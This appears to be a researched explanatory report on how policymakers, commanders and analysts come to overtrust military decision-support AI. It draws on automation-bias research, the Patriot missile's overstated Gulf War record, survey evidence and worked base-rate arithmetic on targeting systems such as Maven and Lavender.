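# Overtrust in Decision-Support AI by Policymakers and Commanders

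## Decision-support AI and the meaning of overtrust

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and offers a finding, forecast or recommendation, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces use these systems to sort intelligence and propose targets, and governments and aid agencies use them to draft assessments and forecast crises. Overtrust means believing a system is more accurate or more beneficial than the evidence supports, and acting on that belief. Anyone from a junior analyst to a head of government can overtrust a system, though the consequences depend a good deal on the decisions they have to make.

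In a hypothetical case, a system compares satellite photographs with intercepted radio traffic and marks a warehouse near a border as a probable missile store. An intelligence analyst, who has the photographs, decides whether to pass the finding on, reject it or request another satellite pass. A commander sees the warehouse as one line in a list of proposed targets, next to an estimate of how many civilians a strike might kill, and decides whether to order the strike. A minister hears in a briefing that the neighbouring state has moved missiles to the border, and decides whether to go to war. The minister may not know that software contributed to the finding.

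If the warehouse turns out to hold fertiliser, all three have relied on the same error, but they had different chances of catching it. The analyst is an operator, someone who works directly with the system's outputs, and could have looked harder at the photographs. The commander, who orders action and answers for it, could have asked how often the system's findings in that region prove right, or could have barred its use there. In 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised commanders to set the time, place and context in which their units may use these systems. Policymakers, who include ministers, senior officials and heads of aid agencies, decide on war and aid and choose which systems to buy, usually without seeing the systems' outputs themselves.

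### What goes in and what comes out

Militaries have used decision-support software since the 1970s, when it ran on hand-written decision trees. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers have since moved towards training models on large bodies of data. One model may pick out tanks in a video feed while another searches intercepted messages, and a large language model may draft the briefing.

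*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes six functions of this software. It organises many kinds of data, including sensor reports, imagery, the positions of friendly units, weather, supply records and social media, into one body of knowledge. It uses that knowledge to generate information for each user's job, and it lets users build their own displays and reports. It also automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, such as sending fire orders to an artillery unit once a human has approved them. It shares its knowledge with other authorised users, and it exchanges data directly with older military systems so nobody has to retype it.

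The output of decision-support AI varies with the user. An air defender gets a report of threatening aircraft and the units that could intercept them. A logistics planner sees which units will soon run short of ammunition. A theatre commander may get an alert about unusual enemy behaviour, with suggestions for deterring it. These are very different sorts of claim, even if they come from the same software. CSET separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, for which nobody has accurate models or directly observed data. Some uncertainty about what the enemy will do next remains however good the software is.

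*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an illustrative strike. Analysts ask for targets and get a ranked list, each entry with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage (harm to civilians and civilian objects). One analyst picks a target and requests strike options, and the software pairs aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only what is already in the area, and the one available munition has a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer must weigh the higher civilian risk against the chance that the target escapes. People make every formal decision, but the software has already determined which targets and options they are choosing between. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover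 such systems, on the presumption that human judgement remains intact, and they reject that presumption.

Four systems come up most often in public discussion:

- The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir supplies to the US military, combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting; it had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.
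- Lavender, an Israeli system that Wood and colleagues describe mainly from journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts, scores people by their phone records, social media connections and changes of address, and ranks them as possible targets.
- Gospel, also Israeli, uses drone footage, intercepts and surveillance data to propose buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets.
- Delta is the Ukrainian counterpart, and brings together intelligence from many sources to support military decisions.

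### Overtrust, automation bias and aversion

Much of the vocabulary of overtrust comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from that attitude. Lee and See call trust overtrust when it exceeds what the system can do, distrust when it falls short, and calibrated trust when it matches. For a decision-maker, calibrated trust means relying on the system in proportion to how often it is right in the conditions at hand.

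The last phrase matters because a system that does well on clear desert imagery may do badly over a cloudy town. Measuring trust against true capability is also difficult in practice, because nobody in a headquarters knows the true capability. Staff have test results, a record of past use, or a vendor's word, so the definition of overtrust given earlier refers to evidence. Under that definition, a commander who stakes lives on an untested system has overtrusted it even if it later proves excellent.

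Automation bias is related to overtrust but not quite the same. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even in the face of contradictory information. It produces two kinds of error. An error of commission means following wrong advice, as when the analyst passes the warehouse on although last week's photograph shows farm machinery at the loading dock. An error of omission means failing to act because no alert came. If the software did not mark a real missile store two streets away, for example, the analyst might miss it even though it is visible in the same photographs.

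Overtrust seems to explain only part of automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) sets out two accounts. On the first, people save effort by letting the computer's cue replace a search they would otherwise have made, whatever they think of the computer. On the second, they defer to the system because they overtrust it. The paper therefore distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which the analyst never opens last week's photograph, from a strong form, in which the analyst sees the farm machinery and passes the finding on anyway.

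Experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues give some support to both explanations of automation bias. When the contrary facts were easy to see, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people followed wrong advice. When people had to search for those facts, attention and effort mattered far more than belief. A busy headquarters probably resembles the second situation more often than the first. If so, warning analysts that AI makes mistakes would leave much of their automation bias in place.

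The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Jovchevski and colleagues note that people often do this after seeing a system make a mistake, even if the system outperforms human judgement. Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Measures that reduce overtrust by lowering trust indiscriminately risk causing aversion instead.

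### The four outcomes of advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or reject it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses names for these four combinations, and the names fit the warehouse case well.

| | The analyst follows the advice | The analyst rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is right** | Correct adherence: a real missile store goes on the target list | Detrimental override: a real missile store stays off the list |
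| **The system is wrong** | Detrimental adherence: a fertiliser warehouse goes on the list | Corrective override: the analyst catches the mistake |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of the field, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Errors of omission also fit the definition of over-reliance if the absence of an alert counts as advice that nothing is there.

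Measuring the four separately shows effects that an overall accuracy score misses. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined two assessments of each car, one based on its photographs and the other on its specifications. Some participants saw both assessments as well as the combined advice. The researchers had made the advice right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. When the assessments agreed, these participants followed both right and wrong advice more often, and became no better at telling one from the other.

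The table is a limited measure of reliance, partly because an analyst who had already decided the warehouse was a missile store before seeing the software agree did not rely on the software. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only cases where the person first commits to a judgement and the advice contradicts it. Few military workflows record that first judgement, so in real operations it is often impossible to say afterwards how much the advice contributed.

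The table also classifies each case by its outcome, which is known only in hindsight. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes asking instead whether the person deferred to whichever of the two, human or system, could be expected to do better. Suppose the system is right about 90 warehouses in 100, and the analyst, working alone, about 75. If the analyst cannot tell the good findings from the bad, following all of them gives 10 errors. Rejecting 20 at random would catch 2 of those errors but discard 18 correct findings, for a total of 26 errors. So 10 cases of detrimental adherence can be the result of a sensible policy, and a single wrong strike does not prove overtrust. This count treats a missed missile store and a bombed fertiliser warehouse as equally bad, which no commander should. If wrongful strikes are given enough weight, it may be better to reject every finding that lacks independent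 confirmation.

### Mistaken belief, accepted risk and ordered compliance

The table shows what people did, but overtrust depends partly on what they believed. Raees and Papangelis observe that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Three different states of mind can lead to the same wrong decision, and writers on military AI often fail to distinguish them.

The analyst may overtrust the system, believing it is better than it is. Kahn and colleagues give a civilian example involving software without AI, in which a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People who thought the system was infallible found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves. The remedy for overtrust is evidence, such as test results from the conditions in which the system is used and training that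 shows people its errors.

The analyst may also know the error rate and accept it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, discuss research suggesting that operators with a heavy workload choose to depend on a tool they know to be imperfect because it frees their attention for other tasks. In their own study of software that prompts radiologists to look at possible breast cancers, automation bias appeared even among users who said they mistrusted the tool. More information about the error rate will do little for people who already know it. Someone with the authority has to decide whether the error rate is legally and practically tolerable, or reduce the workload that makes dependence attractive.

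The third possibility is that the analyst is obeying orders, which are sometimes good. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy pilots launching an F/A-18 from a carrier must keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer handles the launch more safely than they can. Pilots must follow this rule whether or not they trust the computer. When such a procedure is bad, the remedy is to rewrite it and give staff the time and permission to say no.

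The distinction bears on how to describe the reported use of Lavender, in which analysts sometimes spent only seconds on each name. Some writers call this automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues argue instead that if the analysts had no time to check, the resulting deaths come from wrongful use of the system rather than from the analysts' psychology. That seems right about the analysts, but it doesn't settle what their superiors believed. If a superior sets such a pace thinking the list is nearly free of error, the superior has overtrusted the system and made the analysts act on that trust. If the superior knows the error rate and sets the same pace, they have accepted a risk to other people's lives, which has to be judged legally and morally and not just by testing the system's accuracy.

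A rough way to tell these apart is to ask people how many of the system's last hundred findings were wrong and compare their answers with the record. An answer far below the true figure suggests mistaken belief. If the answer is about right, the next step is to ask whether they were free to reject the advice. Real cases will often be mixtures, in which a minister believes the advice, a commander accepts it and an analyst obeys it.

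### One finding and a whole technology

The analyst overtrusts a particular mark on a particular warehouse. A minister is more likely to have a view about AI in general, such as that it will make wars shorter or spare civilians. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between the parts of a system. When specificity is low, people trust or distrust the system as a whole.

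Large platforms probably encourage this. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate data-analysis systems, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). In October 2026 the US Marine Corps made it available to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). One name now covers many functions, and a good record in one of them is weak evidence about the rest. Wood and colleagues make a similar point about the word "AI". A face-recognition tool may mistake one person for another, while a tool that translates intercepted speech may misread a harmless local expression as a threat, and a minister can learn little about either tool from the other's record.

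Officials do talk about the technology as a whole. In September 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, and spoke of "magic on the battlefield", as Harper reported. The figure does not show how many of those targets were correctly identified or how many civilians died.

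The two kinds of overtrust can occur separately. A minister who expects too much of AI may still send back a thinly sourced finding, and an analyst who thinks AI is overhyped may accept a bad one at the end of a long shift. The two mistakes also take different evidence to detect. Inspectors can eventually establish what was in the warehouse. But even a system that was right about every warehouse could raise the death toll by finding more of them to bomb. To learn whether AI targeting spares civilians, researchers would have to compare many strikes made with it against many made without it.

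## Why officials overestimate a new technology

The minister in the warehouse case has probably never used the software that marked the warehouse as a missile store. A minister's opinion of such software comes from other people, including the company selling it, the officers who arranged a demonstration, journalists covering its first use in war, and advisers who warn that a rival state is ahead. Many of these people want the software to succeed, and news of its failures may take years to reach the minister. This is a plausible explanation for why officials expect too much, but researchers have tested only parts of it. The Patriot missile of 1991 contained no modern AI, but its history is useful because Congress later investigated what officials had believed about it and why.

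### The Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War

The American arms company Raytheon built the Patriot to shoot down aircraft, and the US Army later adapted it to intercept short-range missiles. On 15 February 1991, while Iraq was firing Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, President George H. W. Bush visited the Patriot factory and told workers that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they had engaged. He acknowledged that not every interception destroyed its target, but called the system "proof positive that missile defense works" (Bush Presidential Library, *Remarks to Raytheon Missile Systems Plant Employees*, 1991). Three days later, Aviation Week (1991) reported that the Patriot had a perfect record over Saudi Arabia for the first three weeks of the war.

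The Army then lowered its own figure in stages (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, 1999). The lowest figure below comes from *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a review of the evidence by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President Bush | 41 of 42 Scuds intercepted (98 per cent) |
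| March 1991 | US Army | 96 per cent success |
| May 1991 | US Army | 69 per cent success |
| April 1992 | US Army | 59 per cent success, with high confidence in only 25 per cent |
| September 1992 | GAO | Strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 per cent of engagements |

The 59 per cent figure combines a claimed success rate of 70 per cent in about 28 engagements over Saudi Arabia with one of 40 per cent in about 16 over Israel. That is roughly 26 successes in 44 engagements. GAO's 9 per cent would be about four successes.

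In 1991 officials had misleadingly good feedback on the Patriot missile's performance against Scuds. Crews and television viewers saw explosions in the sky, but a Patriot destroys its target by exploding nearby and spraying it with fragments, so a miss also produces an explosion. The Patriot's computer recorded a "probable kill" if the missile had gone off near the point where the Scud ought to have been. According to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, the fuse could go off at up to six times the required distance, too far away to do much damage, and the engagement would still count as a probable kill.

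Conditions in the Gulf also differed from those the designers had prepared for. Richard Davis of GAO testified in *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) that the designers had expected Soviet missiles flying at up to 5,900 feet per second. Iraq's Scuds, modified for longer range, flew at up to 7,200 feet per second and typically broke apart on the way down. Crews fired at least 45 per cent of the 158 Patriots at debris or false targets. In his factory speech, Bush had mocked critics who doubted that test-range results would hold up in battle.

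After the Gulf War, the Army assigned a small team, drawn largely from the office that ran the Patriot programme, to assess the Patriot's performance, and paid Raytheon $520,000 to help with the analysis. One of the team's two main documents was a spreadsheet that an Army manager had compiled from telephone calls to keep colleagues informed. Davis found several cases in which crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The other document was a draft report that relied on one engineer's 24 days of work in Saudi Arabia. The engineer reached the impact sites days or weeks after the impacts, often after people had filled in the craters. The report's author assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone found damage on the ground, but some units had not looked for damage.

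Analysts still disagree about what should replace the Army's figures. Theodore Postol of MIT examined television footage of about 25 interception attempts and concluded that all but two to four had missed by hundreds of metres. The physicist Peter Zimmerman objected that a Scud travels about 35 metres between video frames, so a hit can look like a miss, but that would hardly explain misses of hundreds of metres. Sullivan and colleagues, a panel convened by the American Physical Society, found the objections to the video analysis largely unconvincing. *Response to Science & Global Security Article* objected that Postol and a colleague had defined success so strictly that failure was almost guaranteed. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research company MITRE, pointed out that more than 30 Scuds had come down in inhabited areas of each country without causing the devastation expected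 of their warheads. However, some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged were also duds.

GAO concluded that the data to settle the question did not exist. Crews had not routinely run recording devices, apparently because the Army feared they would make the system malfunction. So the Patriot may have done better than 9 per cent. The claims of 1991 were still overtrust, because they went far beyond the evidence, and they seem to have been sincere. The House Committee on Governmental Operations thought that Bush and General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded US forces in the Gulf, probably did not know their claims were false. It also warned that soldiers in a later war might rely on Patriots to stop nearly all incoming missiles and find that they stopped almost none.

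The Patriot was one of several weapons oversold in the Gulf War. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many claims by manufacturers and the Pentagon about stealth aircraft, Tomahawk missiles and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify.

### Pressure to adopt

Officials choosing AI systems today are under pressure to choose quickly. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. It treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). The department's digital and AI office must arrange for vendors' newest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release and rank projects by speed and impact. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Future funding will depend mainly on how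 much people use a system and on its measured effect on missions.

Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the areas where the War Department must eliminate "blockers", and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

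Officials have reasons to hurry. If a rival fields better software first, soldiers may die because they lack it, and a system that waits two years for approval may run on a model far behind the current ones. The strategy also calls for feedback from operators within days, which would be a great improvement on the telephone calls of 1991. However, a 30-day deadline leaves testers little time to check, for example, whether a new model handles cloudy imagery as well as the one it replaces.

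Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who adopts an unproven system for that reason has accepted a risk, but does not necessarily overestimate the system. Overestimation may come later, because a programme leader who must demonstrate progress every month has an incentive to pick conditions in which the system works, and officials can easily mistake a usage figure for a sign of accuracy once it has passed through a few levels of headquarters. No published study seems to have measured whether the strategy has had these effects.

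Companies add to the pressure by presenting AI weapons as inevitable. Palantir, which supplies Maven, has said that someone will build them, and that the only questions are who and for what purpose. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider quotes the remark in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, an essay on overconfidence in military AI.

Outsiders can do little to correct an inflated impression. Lucy Suchman notes in *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"* that neither the US nor allied militaries publish the details needed to judge whether AI for predicting threats and choosing targets is valid. The Patriot claims were discredited partly because television crews had filmed the interceptions and Israeli newspapers had reported the damage. The public has much less to examine when software ranks names on a classified network.

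Officials may also overrate a tool because they badly need it to work. In a wargame that Schneider describes, players were close to nuclear war and had no good options. They then received a cyber tool for attacking the enemy's nuclear command system, with a warning that the extent and duration of its effects were unclear. Players tended to dismiss the uncertainty and use the tool, especially those who knew little about nuclear strategy. The tool was not AI, and players in a game risk nothing, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Schneider connects the players' behavior with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill in a subject overrate their own competence because they cannot recognize what they don't know.

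### How knowledge of AI affects reliance

Trust in AI may not simply fall as people learn more about it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested a more complicated prediction on 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, China, Japan, South Korea, Britain, France, Russia, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

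Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned each time whether they were right. Ten harder rounds followed, with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture and the aircraft's features partly or wholly obscured. After answering, participants usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answer. In the control rounds, they got no advice. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still in testing and training. They randomly varied who gave the advice, how they described the adviser and whether the advice was correct.

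Horowitz and Kahn measured reliance by how often people changed their answers after advice from the AI. They also scored each participant's background in AI by familiarity (having heard or read about it), experience (having written code or used AI applications) and knowledge (tested with two quiz questions). Knowledge counted for only a fifth of the combined score because the quiz was so hard that just 25 people got full marks. The table gives the estimated probability that a person changed an answer.

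| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined score | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, which suggests that unfamiliarity alone does not cause trust. Reliance peaked at a fairly low score for AI background, but that score was about average for the sample, so the most reliant people were ordinary adults who knew a little about AI. If officials resemble them, a minister who has read some articles and tried a chatbot may be more at risk of overtrust than a colleague who has avoided the subject. However, the differences are modest, and Horowitz and Kahn could not randomly assign people a background in AI, so other traits of those people may explain part of the pattern.

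Changing an answer is also not the same as automation bias, since the advice was sometimes right. Four of the eight kinds of advice were correct and four were wrong, so if participants received them equally often, the adviser was right only half the time. Participants had no way of knowing that, and it was not foolish to defer to an adviser that appeared well tested. The study's appendix gives a better measure of judgement, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one. Among people who had done badly during practice, this share rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped these people choose which advice to take.

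Participants whose general trust in AI was above the median also changed their answers substantially more often when they were told that the algorithm had been extensively tested. The description made less difference to everyone else. A good test report may therefore not correct people's prior opinions, because it may mostly reassure those who already trust AI. Confidence in their own ability made people somewhat less susceptible to the AI's advice. Those who got every practice picture right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

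The participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn defend this choice by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of aircraft identification, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else. Researchers have since repeated the task at West Point, the US Army's academy. But the argument does not apply to ministers, who seldom identify aircraft and who judge systems from briefings, with advisers and budgets to consider.

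### What surveys of officials have measured

There is much less direct evidence about officials. Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, analysed an October 2020 survey of 690 local officials in the United States. Officials who reported using AI more were more supportive of it in many roles, including military surveillance. Each extra point on a 0-to-3 scale of AI use was associated with 0.235 points more support for autonomous vehicles on a five-point scale. An official could earn part of the AI use score by using Netflix, which does not require much expertise.

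This does not necessarily contradict the later experiment, in which the people with the most background in AI relied on it less, because approving of a technology is different from following its advice on a particular picture. The analysis of the officials' answers also assumed a straight-line relationship between AI use and support, so it could not have shown whether that relationship changed at different levels of use.

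The officials' support for AI depended heavily on what it would be used for. Net support was 38 per cent for monitoring military targets but minus 12 per cent for use in military force, and experience with AI did not predict attitudes to that second use. Approval was also a poor guide to personal trust: 39 per cent backed autonomous vehicles as policy more strongly than they were willing to ride in one, while 10 per cent were more willing to ride in one than to back them as policy. A politician who votes to buy a system may therefore have private doubts about it that do not show in votes or speeches.

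Newer surveys add little about overtrust. *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* surveyed about 500 officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and about 500 more in 2023, after it. These local policymakers expressed a mix of concern, optimism and uncertainty. In a survey of 2,000 public employees described by ICMA, an association of local government managers, nearly half already used AI at work and attitudes varied widely.

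Few local officials buy targeting software, and none decide whether to go to war. Military officers are closer to those decisions, and researchers have asked them how far they trust AI for strategic advice. But there seems to be no study that asks ministers or senior commanders how often they think a system is wrong, before and after a vendor's demonstration, and compares their answers with the system's record. Without one, the claim that officials overestimate AI rests on cases like the Patriot missile system, experiments with other groups, and reasoning about incentives.

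### Fast progress and the fielded tool

There is also good evidence that people have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd, who writes about AI and had been more optimistic than most, expected models to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, until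 about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Not every forecast was as inaccurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, while the actual result was 40.7, and that only one of the forecasts it examined was a clear underestimate. But Todd's evidence is strong enough to rule out the simple explanation that officials are credulous because everyone exaggerates AI. An official who believed company leaders' predictions in early 2025 would have been closer to the truth than one who believed superforecasters.

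These forecasts are about how the world's best models score on public tests. The warehouse software is one product, running on whatever model its developers last installed, with imagery of one region, against an enemy who may be trying to fool it. Suppose a minister expected the best models to solve 30 per cent of a set of hard problems this year, and they solved 90 per cent. The same minister believes the warehouse software is right 95 times in 100, when over the border region it is right 70 times. The minister has underestimated AI and overtrusted the software. Learning that AI is better than expected could lead the minister to trust the software even more, although nobody has changed it.

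Errors about general progress are also easier to correct. A benchmark has an answer key, so anyone can compare last year's forecast with this year's score, whereas after a strike nobody may ever establish what was in the warehouse. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP. A model can improve a great deal before the organisations that use it get better results, and this is likely true of headquarters too.

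When a technology improves quickly, an old failure is weak evidence about a new version. By the time physicists were arguing over the videos, the Patriot had gone through two major upgrades, and its defenders reasonably complained that the debate no longer had much to do with the current system. Old successes go out of date in the same way. The Patriots sent to Iraq in 2003 had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, a problem the debate over Scuds had barely touched, and failures to do so contributed to three deaths.

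## What an accuracy figure tells a decision-maker

A decision-maker cannot work out from an accuracy figure alone what share of a system's flags are correct. That share depends on what proportion of real targets the system finds, how often it raises false alarms, and how rare real targets are. A minister who hears that a targeting system is "90 per cent accurate" may conclude that nine in ten of the people or places it flags are real targets. That conclusion can be badly wrong even if the developers tested the system honestly.

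### Rare targets and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of real targets that a system flags. Specificity is the share of everything else that it correctly leaves alone. The base rate is the share of all the cases examined that really are targets. What a commander usually wants to know is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that really are targets, and it follows from the other three:

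Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

In an invented example, System A examines records on one million adults, 1 per cent of whom are combatants. Its sensitivity is 90 per cent, so it flags 9,000 of the 10,000 combatants. Its specificity is 95 per cent, so it also wrongly flags 49,500 of the other 990,000 people. System B has the same sensitivity but a specificity of 99.9 per cent.

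| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Other people flagged | 49,500 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 90% |
| Share of all one million people classified correctly | 95% | 99.8% |

Both systems find 90 per cent of the combatants, so a vendor could truthfully quote that figure for either. The bottom row is not much help, because software that never flagged anyone would score 99 per cent on it. Error rates, including the one journalists have reported for Lavender, are ambiguous in the same way, because an error rate of 10 per cent among the people flagged is very different from 10 per cent among everyone examined.

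Even System B wrongly flags 990 people. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues that targeting software proposes targets so fast that a low margin of error would still put thousands of civilians at risk.

The base rate can change without any change to the software. If half the cases in a test of System A were combatants, about 95 per cent of its flags would be right. If a commander saw that result and then used the system on a whole city, 15 per cent of its flags would be right.

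The base rate might also be very high in some places. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, discuss an argument about war in the western Pacific that Katrina Manson heard while writing a book on Maven. The argument is that if merchant ships and small civilian boats have had time to leave an area of sea, almost everything left there belongs to the enemy, so software that can tell only that something is there may be good enough. If nine in ten of the remaining vessels were hostile, software that flagged every vessel as hostile would be right 90 per cent of the time. The danger is in assuming that the civilians have left, because no test of image recognition can confirm that.

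A positive predictive value of 15 per cent can still be useful. System A has cut the search from a million people to 58,500, and combatants are 15 times as common among them as in the whole population. If an analyst needed ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all would take 9,750 hours, or about a year's work for five analysts. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) recommends a similar division of labour for satellite and drone imagery, with software making the first pass and people interpreting what it finds. Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets such imagery for the US government. But it would be a mistake to treat the list of flags as a list of targets, because about 85 per cent of the people on it are not combatants.

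A second check would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first. Suppose another system has the same sensitivity and specificity as System A but makes independent errors. The two systems would flag the same 8,100 combatants and 2,475 other people, so 77 per cent of the people flagged by both would be combatants. If the other system used the same phone records and made the same mistakes as System A, the figure would stay at 15 per cent, although staff might feel much surer that the people flagged were combatants.

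### Errors in a chain of steps

Errors also accumulate inside a system. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes targeting software as a series of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. Wood and colleagues give the example of Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines image and text models. According to Palantir, it can send an alert when the models' results satisfy rules a user has set.

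Suppose the finding about the warehouse depends on five steps: software spots the building, works out its location, transcribes an intercepted call, translates it, and matches the call to the building. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 per cent. With ten steps it falls to about 60 per cent. A minister could read five test reports, each showing 95 per cent, and not realise that nearly a quarter of the finished findings would contain a mistake.

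Errors are independent if a failure at one step makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. Real steps often share weaknesses, such as a poor signal or an unfamiliar region. When steps fail on the same cases, more findings are free of mistakes. The share of entirely correct findings would be 95 per cent if all five steps always failed together, and 75 per cent if no two ever failed on the same case. The 77 per cent that results from independent errors is therefore close to the worst result that these error rates allow.

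But an average can hide where the failures are. Suppose each step is right 99 per cent of the time in clear weather and 91 per cent of the time in storms, and half the cases come from each. Each step still averages 95 per cent, and all five are right in about 79 per cent of cases overall, but that figure is 95 per cent in clear weather and only 62 per cent in storms.

Shared weaknesses make a chain of steps that must all work less likely to fail, but they make a set of checks more likely to fail, because only one check needs to catch the mistake. Two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of errors will together miss 1 per cent if their lapses are independent, and the full 10 per cent if they overlook the same ones.

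Multiplying the accuracy rates of the steps can also exaggerate the risk of a wrong conclusion. The 77 per cent is the share of findings with no mistake at any step, but a finding with a mistake may still be correct. A mistranslated word may not change the conclusion, and a later step may expose an earlier mistake.

### From the test to the field

A test figure describes how one version of a system did on one set of cases. The published figures for Maven's image recognition are all old now, and they vary widely with the cases. In late 2017, a week into its first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* describes later tests in which the software identified objects about 60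 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that the rate fell to about 30 per cent in snow. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, mentions models with a success rate of 70 per cent in Afghanistan and 30 per cent in the Philippines.

Most of these percentages seem to measure how often the software recognised objects that were present. None comes with a false-alarm rate, so they cannot show how many of Maven's flags were correct.

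There seem to be no newer public test figures. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the system has improved dramatically since the Army's exercises of 2023 and 2024. The result it quotes from those exercises concerns staffing, with roughly 20 people matching the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. The Modern War Institute at West Point (2026) notes that algorithms can surpass people in how much they identify without being more accurate. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's accuracy as high. Khlaaf puts the baseline accuracy of military AI at 30 to 60 per cent, without naming a test. AI models have improved a lot since 2024, so the old figures probably understate what Maven can do now, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

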